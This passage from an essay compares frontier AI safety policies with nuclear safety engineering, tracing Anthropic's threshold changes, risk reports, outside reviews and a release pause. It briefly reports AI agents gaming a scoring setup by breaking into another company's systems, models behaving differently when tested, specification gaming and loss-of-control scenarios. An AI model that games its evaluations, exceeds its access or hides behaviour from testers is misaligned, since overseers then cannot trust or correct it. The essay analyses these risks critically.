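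### A guess behind a firm-looking line

Critics can argue that such combinations make guesses look like measurements. In the worked example, a threshold of 14 per cent seems precise, and a careful trial could show which side of it a model falls on. But the threshold depends on an invented figure of 20 attempts a year, and a reader who sees only the threshold would not know that. A company that wanted to release its model could assume two attempts instead of 20 and raise the threshold to 22 per cent without adding any safeguards. Koessler and colleagues accept that companies could exploit the uncertainty in this way to get the results they want, with an "added veneer of plausibility".

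They reply that companies already make these judgements implicitly whenever they release a model. A company that sets a capability threshold without calculation still accepts some level of risk, but gives outsiders no figure to dispute. They also suggest ways to make manipulation harder. A regulator could check the estimates, or require companies to use outside assessors. Different people could estimate each stage of a biological attack, from the first idea to the release of the weapon, so that no single assessor could easily manipulate the overall estimate.

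This reply is convincing only if the company publishes its assumptions along with the threshold. The company should also test how much the threshold changes when the assumptions change, as the NRC expects of reactor owners. If the number of attempts could be anywhere from two to 200, the threshold could be from 11 to 22 per cent. A cautious company would choose 11 per cent, and a company that chose 14 per cent would have to explain why.

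The NRC also avoids treating its limits as more exact than they are. It describes the lines between its risk categories as "intentionally blurry", and its reviewers look harder at a proposal the closer it comes to one. They may accept a change slightly above a line if the owner can show that the estimate was pessimistic. But an owner with permission to approve its own changes can't approve one whose figure is over the line, and has to make its case to the NRC instead. AI companies usually approve their own releases, so on this precedent they should treat their thresholds as firm and let someone else decide on any exceptions.

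A regulator could also improve the guesses. Koessler and colleagues point out that AI companies know what their models can do and how people use them, while governments have intelligence about how many people want to cause a catastrophe and how capable they are. If a company published its figure of 20 attempts a year, officials with better information could correct it.

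## Are capability thresholds a form of design basis?

The 14 per cent threshold in the worked example came from an explicit calculation. AI companies publish thresholds described in words, which at first sight look more like a reactor's list of design-basis accidents. People decide in advance which dangers matter, testers check each new model for them, and the results determine which protections the company needs.

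Anthropic's policy is a good test of the comparison because it was the first framework of its kind and the company has published every version. The versions that applied from September 2023 to February 2026 came closest to the deterministic method. The last of these was *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025).

### The older Anthropic policy as a design basis

A deterministic analysis starts from a fixed list of dangers. Anthropic's list covered two kinds, weapons of mass destruction and automated AI research, with two thresholds for each. A model crossed the lower weapons threshold if it could significantly help someone with, for example, an undergraduate science degree to make and use such a weapon. The company also kept a watch list of worrying abilities for which it couldn't yet define a threshold, and hacking was the only entry. The NRC's list for reactors also grew as reviewers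 thought of new dangers, but reactor owners, unlike Anthropic, can't edit the list that applies to them.

The policy contained no probabilities, and Anthropic never estimated how many people would try to build a weapon or how many would succeed. But it consulted specialists and forecasters before choosing the thresholds, so likelihood still influenced which ones it chose, much as it influenced which pipe breaks regulators considered credible.

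The testing rules were pessimistic. Testers had to assume that attackers might use prompts to bypass the model's restrictions or might steal its weights, so they tested versions without the safety training that could hide an ability. They also had to allow for the extra tools and training that a realistic attacker could add. If they couldn't show that a model was below a threshold, the company had to treat the model as having crossed it.

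In practice, Anthropic applied the policy less strictly, and the policy's version history lists several lapses from its first year (Anthropic, 2026). Some tests left out basic elicitation techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts. The first version also called for a safety margin equivalent to scaling up the model's training sixfold, but in one area Anthropic had not designed its tests to establish that margin because its methods could not predict that far ahead with confidence.

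The comparison is weaker for pass/fail criteria. A reactor's fuel either stays below the maximum allowed temperature or exceeds it. Anthropic's test of its safeguards required the company to show that realistic attackers were "highly unlikely" to get consistent, seriously dangerous help from the model. A footnote left open how long the testers should try, how much access they should have and what result would count as a failure. The policy therefore had a requirement but no acceptance criterion in the nuclear sense.

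Finally, a design basis determines how much protection a plant needs. Anthropic's lower thresholds did the same for models. A model that crossed the lower weapons threshold needed the protections Anthropic called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3). If the company couldn't provide these or an equivalent stopgap, it had to withdraw the model or, if the weights were not secure enough, delete them. It also had to pause the training of any model at least as capable until the security was ready. For the higher thresholds, Anthropic expected to require ASL-4, which it promised to describe in a later update. Those thresholds therefore identified which dangers to prepare for but did not yet determine how much protection was needed.

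### Hazard categories and the design basis threat

A more basic difference is that a capability threshold describes how dangerous the source of harm is, while a design-basis accident is something that happens to a plant. The analyst checks whether the plant survives it. For the toy plant, the equivalent of a capability threshold would be a limit on the amount of radioactive fuel in the core, above which the plant counts as more dangerous. A model that crosses a capability threshold likewise moves into a more dangerous class and needs stronger protection. It hasn't failed a test, whereas a plant that can't survive its design-basis accident has failed and needs a better design.

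Nuclear engineers have a separate method for sorting sources by danger. The US Department of Energy puts its nuclear facilities into three hazard categories, according to whether a release could seriously harm people beyond the site, only people on the site, or only people close to the release. Analysts assign the category as if there were no safeguards, because the category determines how thorough the safeguards must be. Anthropic's testers removed the model's safety training for a similar reason.

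Biologists make the same separation. They assign a pathogen to a risk group, which describes the organism, and a laboratory to a biosafety level, which describes the building and its procedures. Anthropic loosely modelled its AI Safety Levels on biosafety levels. A capability threshold corresponds to a risk group, and ASL-3 to a biosafety level. The comparison is imperfect because an AI model, unlike a stored virus, can become more dangerous when somebody writes better software for it. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy therefore called for new tests once six months of such improvements had accumulated.

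The older policy did contain something close to a design basis, in its security rules rather than its thresholds. Operators of American nuclear plants must defend them against a "design basis threat", the NRC's description of the attackers that guards must be able to defeat. It includes well-trained people willing to die, help from an insider, vehicle bombs and cyberattacks. The NRC keeps the details secret and tests the guards with mock assaults, but nobody has to calculate how likely an attack is.

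Anthropic's ASL-3 security standard similarly described the attackers it covered. The company had to protect its model weights against criminal gangs, terrorists, corporate spies, ordinary insiders and state hackers who were not specifically targeting it. It did not have to stop states that were specifically targeting it, or about ten other groups with comparable resources. In May 2025, eight days before it first put the standard into force, Anthropic extended the exclusion for sophisticated insiders from those working for a state to all of them.

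The NRC also leaves out some attackers. A plant's owner doesn't have to defend it against an enemy state, because that is the government's job. Anthropic instead excluded some attackers because it expected further tests to confirm that the model would not make them much more dangerous. Once a model is capable enough to do so, that reason no longer applies, but no army takes over guarding the weights.

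Capability thresholds are therefore better understood as hazard categories than as a design basis. A framework's design basis, if it has one, is its description of what the safeguards must withstand. A company that promised "strong safeguards" without naming the attacks they have to stop would have no design basis, even if its thresholds were precise. A model that pursues its own goals is harder to fit into this scheme because there is no outside attacker to describe. For that danger, version 2.2 called for a written case that the company had reduced the risk to an acceptable level, which is closer to a safety case than to a design basis.

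### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework has the same two parts. Its "High" and "Critical" levels cover biology and chemistry, hacking, and AI self-improvement, and separate safeguards have to reduce the risk of severe harm. OpenAI defined severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage, but didn't set an acceptable probability for it. It also reserved the right to relax its requirements if a competitor released a dangerous model without comparable safeguards.

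The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework calls its thresholds "critical capability levels". Testers set an alert threshold below each level, so that the company has time to prepare before a model reaches it. When a model reaches a level, the company prepares a safety case for releasing the model, and an internal body decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

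The companies set their thresholds for automated AI research at very different levels. OpenAI's "Critical" level includes a model that helps produce a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months running. Google DeepMind's level requires progress to accelerate "substantially", without a figure. Anthropic's current threshold is a doubling of the rate of progress. These differences suggest that no engineering fact determines the thresholds, whereas a reactor owner can't choose a fuel temperature limit to suit the company.

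### From required safeguards to a "strong argument"

By early 2026, Anthropic was having trouble applying its own thresholds. On 10 February it decided that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached the lower threshold for AI research, which was the ability to do all the work of an entry-level researcher. It admitted that ruling out that ability required assessments "more subjective than we would like". Two weeks later, it published version 3.0 of the policy, which no longer contained that threshold.

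Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July, keeps the structure introduced in Version 3.0, a complete rewrite of the policy. It still lists capability thresholds, and for each one it gives the measures Anthropic plans to take whatever its competitors do and the measures Anthropic thinks the whole industry should take. Anthropic promises to keep protections at least as strong as ASL-3 against chemical and biological weapons. Security against state-backed thieves is now only a recommendation to the industry, which Anthropic says it cannot commit to following alone.

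Most of the recommendations ask a developer to make a "strong argument" that catastrophe will not become significantly more likely, and let the developer choose how to make it. Anthropic explains that AI is changing too fast to specify in advance which tests will show that a model has crossed a threshold, or which safeguards will then be enough. This is a fundamental objection to the deterministic method, which depends on specifying both in advance.

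Anthropic's main reason for the rewrite was competition. It argued that if one careful company stopped to improve its safeguards while the others carried on, the companies with the weakest protections would set the pace. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an assessment for the research organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund report a second reason. Crossing a threshold could trigger very expensive safeguards or even a pause, so the company had an incentive not to declare that a model had crossed one.

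Williams and Freund first reacted negatively to Anthropic's new policy, mainly because it drops the commitment to pause if the company can't make a model safe enough. They think this makes Anthropic more likely to release models with unacceptable risks. A report that admits a high risk would shock the public less than a pause would, and other companies may use the change as an excuse to weaken their own policies.

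On reflection they became more favourable, because Anthropic had not weakened any existing protection and had never clearly defined ASL-4. The old commitment was also less firm than it looked, since a footnote allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to cross the same threshold without equivalent ones. They would rather a company were honest about its limits than leave in place a promise it would not honour.

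Harsher critics had read the policy as a promise to stop if a model became too dangerous to handle, and some say they relied on it. They argue that a rule binds nobody if the company can rewrite it when it becomes inconvenient. The nuclear comparison supports them on this point. Regulators have changed the design basis many times, sometimes because a requirement cost too much for the safety it added, but a plant owner has to obey a requirement until the regulator agrees to change it. The footnote makes the promise weaker than some people believed and no more useful as a safety standard.

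### The risk reports

In place of the old commitment, Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months, covering its public models and the most dangerous of those it uses only internally. Each report has to estimate the risk that remains after safeguards and explain whether the benefits justify it. The chief executive and the official responsible for the policy then decide whether the company can proceed. If their case depends heavily on the argument that competitors are just as dangerous, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that oversees the company, must also approve the report.

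The second report, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), came out in August. A security writer's commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), counts 186 pages and four categories of danger, none rated above "low". Anthropic had raised the rating for misaligned models from "very low" to "low", and had revised its assessment of known chemical and biological weapons for the worse after discovering an eleven-month gap in its classifiers, the filters that block dangerous requests.

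A deterministic rule could have helped with that gap. Version 2.2 required several layers of defence against misuse, but it had no equivalent of the nuclear single-failure rule. Such a rule would have required Anthropic to show beforehand that its other layers were sufficient if the classifiers failed. Anthropic would then have known how much eleven months without full protection mattered, instead of having to work it out afterwards.

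Anthropic's version history describes the reports as ones that "quantify risk", but the reports give their ratings, and the steps that lead to them, in words. The section on misalignment, for example, argues that severe hidden misalignment running through a model's behaviour is "very unlikely", and that if it exists, catastrophic harm is "somewhat likely to be mitigated". These are like two branches on an event tree, but their probabilities can't be multiplied without numbers. If "very unlikely" means 1 in 20 and mitigation works 60 per cent of the time, the chance that the misalignment exists and mitigation fails is 1 in 50. If the figures are 1 in 1,000 and 80 per cent, the chance is 1 in 5,000. Both readings of the words are reasonable, but most people would not call both results low.

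Outside reviewers have criticized parts of the reports. In the first, published in February, Anthropic argued that the catastrophic risk from its models automating research was very low. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that Anthropic had not adequately supported this claim. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, praised the August report for covering both the total risk and the risk relative to competitors. He found it odd that the report did not list cyberattacks among the main dangers, and complained that Anthropic conceded several objections without changing its conclusions.

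The policy has therefore moved from something like a deterministic standard towards a safety case with an informal estimate of risk. It now reflects the uncertainty more accurately and covers more of the company's reasoning, but outsiders have fewer fixed criteria for checking a decision.

### A threshold for AI-accelerated research

Anthropic has redefined its threshold for AI research more often than any of its others. The threshold is meant to give warning that AI is speeding up its own development so much that other dangers could arrive very quickly.

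| Version | What crosses the threshold | What Anthropic then has to do |
|---|---|---|
| 2.2 (May 2025), lower level | A model can do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher | Meet the ASL-3 security standard and write a case that the risks from misaligned goals are acceptable |
| 2.2 (May 2025), higher level | A model can dramatically accelerate progress | Meet at least the ASL-4 security standard, against state-level thieves |
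| 3.0 (February 2026) | A model can compress two years of 2018–2024 progress into one | Pursue its own published safety goals |
| 3.4 (July 2026) | Models could replace all its researchers and research engineers at competitive cost, or the company observes or expects a doubling of the rate of progress, plausibly due in large part to automation | Carry out ambitious security projects, log and analyse all critical AI development, test models for misalignment and publish the findings |

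In Anthropic's example of a doubling, the computing power developers use and the efficiency with which they train models each triple in a normal year, for a ninefold scale-up. At double the rate, developers would make two years of progress in one, which is 9 × 9, or an 81-fold scale-up. The company warns that making researchers twice as productive doesn't necessarily double the rate of progress.

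The threshold needs a baseline, and choosing one takes judgement. Anthropic compares the current rate with the fastest it has observed without significant help from AI, over at least three generations of models, and with the rate it would expect without such help, which nobody can observe directly.

In August, Anthropic told the public that AI was making its research much faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". It was less certain in the private version of the report, where, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), it put its central estimate just below two and said that exceeding two overall seemed plausible. METR, which read both versions, calculated from one of the private figures that progress had accelerated by a factor of 1.97. In Anthropic's example, that would mean a 76-fold scale-up in a year, compared with 81-fold for a factor of 2. A safety engineer would not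 treat those results as different, even though the threshold separates them.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, agreed that the catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low. But it found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold, which it described as an early warning. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) adds that most of the researchers concerned, at both METR and Anthropic, leaned towards thinking the models had not.

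METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) came out the same day. Most of the team thought Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but a factor of 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised them. In Anthropic's example, that range corresponds to a scale-up of between 17-fold and 729-fold in a year. Part of the uncertainty comes from the benchmarks. METR's main analysis of test scores gave a factor of 1.9, but other assumptions about how difficulty varies between tasks, most of which fitted the data about equally well, gave factors from 1.1 to 2.9. Anthropic may also have had a slow period before late 2025, which would exaggerate the later acceleration.

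METR attributed roughly 80 per cent of the acceleration to AI, though it called this a subjective estimate. Readers can't check most of these judgements, because Anthropic redacted the majority of the evidence that METR found most informative. The company said the details could help other developers speed up.

Documents that Anthropic filed before selling shares to the public show that its own position changed in just over two weeks. On 26 October, it warned investors that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards. On 2 November, it added that it had previously failed to notice such an acceleration in time, and that it might "imminently" meet the threshold. On 9 November, it published its safety assessment of a new model, Claude Mythos 5.2, and said it did not think the model had met the threshold. The next day, it told investors that the company had met the threshold,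 based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models.

As Zinner points out, the last two statements are compatible, because one concerns a single model and the other the direction of the company's research. They also show how much this threshold now differs from a hazard category. A hazard category describes a particular source, which an inspector can examine. Anthropic declared a threshold met because of models that outsiders could not examine, some of which may not have existed yet.

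There is good reason to count expected acceleration, because a threshold based only on observation might come too late. By the time test scores show that progress has doubled, the company has already done the faster research and may be using its results. Nuclear regulators also judge a plant's safety before it runs, but they can check the calculations. Outsiders cannot check Anthropic's forecast, because the company has not published which future models it has in mind, how much acceleration it expects or when.

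### The pause in November

On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security could keep up with the pace of development (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). He also said the company had separately delayed the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January.

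The evidence suggests that the announcement was not directly caused by the company's declaration, less than three weeks earlier, that the threshold had been met. Version 3.4 doesn't require a pause when the company crosses this threshold. Anthropic promises to delay development if it has a clear lead over its competitors and can't show that the risk is contained, but Amodei wrote that the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

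Amodei gave other reasons too. In the passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), he said the company had recently decided to require a higher standard of alignment and security for its next generation of models than it had at the time. He called the delay proactive and said no incident had prompted it. Neither *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) nor *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) mentions the threshold as a reason for either measure.

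The threshold and the pause probably both stem from concern about how fast AI is progressing. In September, two months before the declaration, Amodei was already calling for a slowdown in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), and his first concern was how drastically AI progress had sped up since the summer. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), published in November, he still called a complete halt to AI development infeasible and undesirable, but argued for slowing down enough to get through a dangerous period safely. The decision to delay, however, looks like a judgement by the company's leaders rather than the automatic result of a test.

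Under the old policy, version 2.2, a model that dramatically accelerated progress needed at least ASL-4 security, and Anthropic had to specify the safeguards before training or deploying such a model. If Anthropic had kept that rule, it would have had to define a standard of protection against state-level thieves and meet it, however long that took. The actual delay also gives Anthropic time to improve security, but the company can resume once it is satisfied with its own progress. Nolan reports that it may extend the delay if it isn't satisfied by January. One reader of StanislavKrym's post wondered whether Anthropic would have spent those weeks refining already-trained models in any case, which outsiders have little way of knowing.

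These events give some support to both sides of the argument about version 3. Its defenders predicted that a company would be more willing to admit crossing a threshold if the admission didn't force it to stop. Anthropic did admit it, relying on a forecast when it could have waited for firmer evidence, and then took a burdensome precaution that its policy didn't require. But in August it had told the public that the factor was "not yet" two when its private estimate was almost exactly two, even though crossing the threshold would not have forced a pause. Removing the penalty may make a company less tempted to round down, but evidently some temptation remains.

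They also suggest that a doubling of progress is a poor pass-or-fail criterion. The measurement's uncertainty is larger than the gap between normal progress and the threshold, so careful people with the same data can disagree about whether the company has crossed it. A doubling works better as an alarm that prompts a closer look. An alarm can be imprecise if a false one does little harm, but a rule that stops a company's main business needs a measurement that both the company and its critics would accept.

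Some of what Amodei announced would be easier to check. After training a model that "advances the frontier", Anthropic will wait 14 days before using it in research to make later models more capable. People could disagree about which models advance the frontier, but once they agree, an evaluator inside the company needs only the date training ended and the usage logs to check the wait. Amodei wants a law requiring a longer wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, for models significantly more powerful than their predecessors.

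## Can the dangers of a general-purpose model be listed in advance?

Every capability threshold, design-basis accident and event-tree branch covers a danger that somebody thought of beforehand, so the deterministic and probabilistic methods share a weakness. If a danger is missing from the list, only spare margin or luck protects people from it. Nuclear engineers have worked with this weakness for decades, but a reactor does one job, while people can ask a general-purpose model to help with almost anything.

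### Why a fixed list is hard to write

Touzet and colleagues call a fixed list of accidents "unworkable" for advanced AI, partly because of the range of things a model might do. An aircraft's designers start from a specification, but AI developers discover many of a model's abilities only after training it (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, 2026). The model's behaviour also varies with the wording of a request and with the tools it can use, so a list that seemed complete at release could soon be out of date.

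Unlike coolant in a pipe, a model can also search for and find ways around a boundary, even a clearly stated one. A model trained to get a high score may find a way to do so without doing the task, which researchers call specification gaming. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a hacking test broke into another company's systems, apparently to learn how the scoring worked.

Finally, nobody can test some of the worst outcomes directly. Developers can't stage a real loss of control to see whether their safeguards hold, and they don't know which measurements would show that one was close. Nuclear engineers don't test a reactor by melting it down either, but they can use physics to calculate what would happen. AI developers must rely more on tests, and a model that detects that it is being tested may behave differently elsewhere.

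For these reasons, the list can't be complete, but the NRC's list never was either. It left out the loss of all AC power, for example. An incomplete list is still useful if other layers of protection cover some of what it omits. The second reason is the most serious because a model that works around one safeguard may also work around the next.

The lists in use today concentrate on familiar dangers. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) sorts 210 safety benchmarks by how well people understand the risks tested. Only 33 deal with risks that researchers expect but don't yet understand well, and two deal with unforeseen behaviour. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve companies' frameworks and gave most close to zero for commitments to look for unknown risks.

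Those scores measure written commitments against criteria adapted from SaferAI's own proposal, and a company may do more than it promises. The Future of Life Institute (2025), a campaign group that grades AI companies, found that Anthropic's policy did not specify a way to find new kinds of risk before a release. The institute added that Anthropic did run adversarial tests and paid outsiders to report flaws through a bug bounty, and that these could reveal unknown threats.

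### What each method misses

In a PRA, a missing scenario adds nothing to the total risk, even though it can be more likely than all the listed scenarios combined. Suppose an analyst lists ten scenarios, each with a probability of 1 in 100,000 per year, and reports a total risk of 1 in 10,000. If the analyst has overlooked an eleventh scenario with a probability of 1 in 1,000, the true risk is eleven times the reported one. Better data about the first ten would make the total more precise but would not correct this error.

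The reviewers of the Reactor Safety Study could say that three years of scrutiny had turned up no new accident that would double the study's estimate. Nobody can offer that reassurance about AI. Jackson and colleagues explain that a traditional PRA assumes analysts can specify in advance how a system might fail, which they think is untrue of frontier AI. They cite the many diverse and overlapping entries in the MIT AI Risk Repository as a sign that the field is far from having a standard list.

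A fixed list of severe accidents tends to miss combinations of minor failures, such as the stuck valve and the misread instruments at Three Mile Island. In an AI example from Touzet and colleagues, an automated filter approves a disguised request for a dangerous laboratory protocol, and the people who could overrule it respond too late. Both failures are ordinary, and neither looks like a catastrophe by itself. A PRA can model this combination by putting both failures under an "and" gate, but only if the analyst thinks of it.

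Capability thresholds also miss harm caused by a model's incompetence, because they detect only dangerous skills. Suppose 100 million people a year ask a chatbot about a symptom, and one in a million dies because the answer was wrongly reassuring. Those 100 deaths a year would be too few to meet OpenAI's definition of severe harm, which starts at thousands of deaths. A PRA that included medical advice might rank this danger near the top.

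Probabilistic risk assessment is harder when there is no record of past incidents. The ransomware model could start from crime statistics, but a model of losing control over an AI system would have no comparable baseline. Each of its factors would be a guess, so the risk estimate obtained by multiplying them would be a guess too. A deterministic rule avoids this problem because it doesn't need a probability.

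Intelligent attackers are another weak point, because they learn. Touzet and colleagues use the example of phishing, in which criminals send deceptive messages to steal passwords. A simple risk model treats attempts as independent and equally likely to succeed. If each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of success, an attacker who makes 100 attempts has about a 10 per cent chance of getting in. If the attacker instead learns from every failure, so that the second attempt has a 2 in 1,000 chance, the third 3 in 1,000 and so on, the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts is over 99 per cent. Data from the first few attempts would look almost the same in both cases.

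Using both methods closes some of these gaps, but it still leaves the dangers nobody has thought of.

### Safety for a stated use

Heidy Khlaaf, a safety engineer, thinks the problem comes from assessing a model without saying what it is for. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (Khlaaf, 2023) borrows from driverless cars the idea of an operational design domain, which is a description of the conditions in which a system is meant to work. A car that is safe on a motorway in clear weather may not be safe in a city or in snow, so its makers assess it for particular roads and weather. Aviation regulators likewise approve a particular aircraft design against particular requirements. Khlaaf argues that without a defined domain, a general model has so many applications that assessing its risk is "intractable".

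An assessor who follows this method first chooses one application, then works through the people involved, the parts of the system that could cause or transmit harm, the groups who might suffer discrimination, and the assets at stake, looking for hazards in combinations of these. One of Khlaaf's examples is a program that classifies skin cancers and misses some on darker skin because its training data contained too few such cases. Khlaaf's starting list has 17 areas of application and eight kinds of people. These alone make 136 pairs to consider, which is a reason to assess one application at a time.

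Khlaaf also objects to treating AI failures like pump failures. Identical pumps fail at random, at a rate engineers can measure, whereas software fails systematically, whenever it meets conditions that its design handles badly. A program that mishandles 29 February could run perfectly for nearly four years, and its record up to then would be no guide to the failure. Software engineers normally respond with rigorous design, but the design of an AI model determines how it learns rather than what it learns. Khlaaf left estimating likelihoods to later research, so the method produces a better list of hazards but not a total risk.

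The main difficulty with listing dangers by a model's stated use is that some dangers arise outside that use. Someone who wants to build a weapon may try to use the model for it even if the developer assessed the model only for customer service. An agent working inside an AI company may cause harm before the company has any customers. A stated domain protects people from such dangers only if something keeps the model within it.

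### Borrowed terms

Khlaaf returned to the subject two years later in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025), written with Sarah Myers West, a colleague at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry. They accuse AI companies of "safety revisionism", by which they mean using the vocabulary of safety engineering without its methods. They are mainly concerned with military AI, where an official might approve a system because the words sound familiar.

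| Term | Meaning in established practice | Use that Khlaaf and Myers West criticise |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | The system doesn't harm people or its surroundings, even when it works as intended | The model follows human intentions, or lacks certain capabilities |
| Safety case | An argument that a system meets a predetermined risk limit in a specific use | A document from which the company derives its own targets |
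| Red-teaming | A staged attack to see whether an organisation detects it and responds | Prompting a model for harmful answers, then adjusting its safeguards |

The middle row refers to Google DeepMind's framework, in which the target for how well safeguards should resist attack is "based on a safety case". Khlaaf and Myers West object that this is backwards. They argue that society should first decide how much risk it will tolerate, and the developer should then show that the system stays within that limit, because a company that also chooses the target decides how many deaths are acceptable.

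This criticism applies better to the companies' policies than to all the research. Buhl and colleagues, for instance, tie each safety case to a particular operational context, much as older industries do. In April 2025, Khlaaf and Myers West also treated dangerous capabilities as largely speculative. That part of their argument became less convincing the following month, when Anthropic put its ASL-3 protections into force.

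Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), safety engineers at the University of York, make a similar complaint in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* but want to fix how safety cases are made. They observe that most AI safety cases argue that a finished model is safe because tests found nothing wrong with it. An aircraft engine, by contrast, is safe because engineers made careful decisions throughout its development, and a bird-strike test only adds to that evidence. They think developers should start identifying hazards before training a model and continue until they retire it.

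Specialists disagree about whether a safety case is the right place for that search. Touzet and colleagues think it isn't, because the author of a safety case looks for enough evidence to show that the system is safe, and a persuasive argument can hide failures that nobody examined. Khlaaf and Myers West reply to this kind of criticism that a proper safety case already includes a hazard analysis and "defeaters", which are reasons the argument might be wrong. Both views can be right, since a developer who skips the hazard analysis can still write a persuasive document.

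### An allowance for the unknown

In *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, Collman, Rogero and Brewer reviewed five companies' frameworks in 2025. Their essay is part of a series from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that has long warned about superintelligent AI, but the views in it are their own. They compare AI development to walking through a minefield, where a company has to avoid the mines it can detect, get better at detecting them, and avoid the ones it can't yet detect. They found that the frameworks did best at avoiding detectable dangers and barely attempted to avoid the ones companies can't yet detect.

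Collman and colleagues' best example is persuasion. In its policy, Anthropic acknowledged that highly persuasive models might be dangerous but made no commitments about them, because it didn't understand the ability well enough. It also promised a "compelling case" that no danger it had left untested posed a substantial risk. Collman and colleagues point out that the two statements conflict. A company could reasonably leave persuasion out after showing that the risk was small, but not because it didn't know how large the risk was.

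Under one proposal, each company would estimate the total risk, including the chance that it has failed to anticipate a dangerous ability, the chance that its tests have missed one, and the chance that its safeguards won't be enough. None of the five frameworks described a process for making these estimates.

Collman and colleagues accept that any figure for unknown dangers would be a guess, but they think a company should publish its guess so that others can dispute it. Leaving the figure out has the same effect as setting it to zero, which is a worse guess. A company could start from its own record. If one in five of its releases had revealed a serious danger that was missing from the list, it would have little reason to assume that the next release would reveal none. Collman and colleagues think that superintelligence would probably end in disaster, but their point about the missing figure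 also holds for people who are much more optimistic.

The frameworks have become more complete since then, but the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that they sometimes lacked quantitative thresholds and independent audits.

### Narrower uses

Engineers can make the list manageable by limiting what the model can do. *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (2026) proposes this for agents with a single task. Engineers work out which movements of information would be dangerous, then enforce rules that make those movements impossible, whatever the model outputs. For example, an agent that books hospital appointments might need to read a patient's record, but a rule outside the model could stop anything in that record from reaching an external email address. This resembles the guards that Bloomfield and Rushby recommend. The proposal is still a vision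 for task-specific agents, not a result from a general-purpose model.

Lee and colleagues have applied their safety-case method to a government system that uses AI to evaluate tenders, another task with clear limits. Narrowing the use makes it much easier to search for hazards. But it also gives up much of what makes a general-purpose model valuable, so a company is unlikely to accept it for its main product. It is more realistic for particular high-risk uses, such as running the toy plant's pumps.

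### Structured hazard searches

Safety engineers also have methods to search for hazards more thoroughly than a group of experts can by brainstorming. AI researchers have explored Nancy Leveson's System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) more than any other such method. It treats accidents as failures of control rather than failures of parts.

The analyst begins with the losses to prevent, such as deaths outside the toy plant, and the hazardous conditions that could lead to them, such as an overheated core. The analyst then draws a diagram of who or what controls each part of the system and what information comes back, and asks four questions about every command in it. For the command to run an emergency pump, the questions are what happens if the operator doesn't give it when it is needed, gives it when it would do harm, gives it too late, or stops the pump too soon. Finally, the analyst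 asks why each of these might happen. An operator who misjudges how much water is in the reactor might stop the pump too soon, roughly as at Three Mile Island, so the analyst can find that accident without assuming that the pump is faulty.

*Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) applies the method to a published sketch of a safety case for a hypothetical AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might leak the company's secrets. Mylius followed one hazard and examined four unsafe actions in detail. The causes included faulty software, but also security staff who lacked the authority to shut the agent down when research managers objected. Commercial pressure to finish the work could also prevent a shutdown. The original sketch did not state these causes explicitly.

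This result is encouraging but modest. Mylius acknowledges that the sketch was not meant to be exhaustive and that other systematic methods might have found the same causes. Nobody has shown that STPA would find dangers that a leading company's own specialists had missed. Mylius proposes testing this with a pilot in which one or two people apply STPA to a single threat and compare the results with the company's existing analysis.

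Google ran a pilot of this kind on the reliability of its online services. Mylius reports that two engineers working part-time for five months found defects behind at least four major incidents that an earlier analysis would probably have prevented. The pilot took little work, but it covered ordinary software, not a general-purpose model.

*STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) offers a set of prompts to help analysts find AI-specific causes of loss of control. It demonstrates them on an imagined intelligence agency that uses AI agents to monitor chats. The work has gaps in some of the cases that worry AI developers most. It doesn't yet fully cover groups of AI agents, systems that improve themselves, or systems that no single person or program controls, and the paper describes its use on AI with human-level general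 abilities as an open question.

Mylius also suggests that AI could do part of the work, because STPA breaks the analysis into small, well-defined tasks. The analysis would then depend on another system that can fail. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) applies STPA to an AI tool for hazard analysis. It reports, for example, that the tool could email a report with unresolved errors and that someone could steer its conclusions by tampering with the description of the system.

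None of these analyses examined how a leading developer deploys its own frontier model. STPA also starts from losses that someone has already named, so it is better at finding new ways for a known harm to occur than at finding new kinds of harm.

### Classes of harm and growing lists

A developer can also prepare for a class of harm without listing every way it could happen. A containment building helps contain radiation no matter what caused the core to melt, and the ability to shut a model down could help with many different failures. Wisakanto and colleagues' hazard search for AI is also organized by class.

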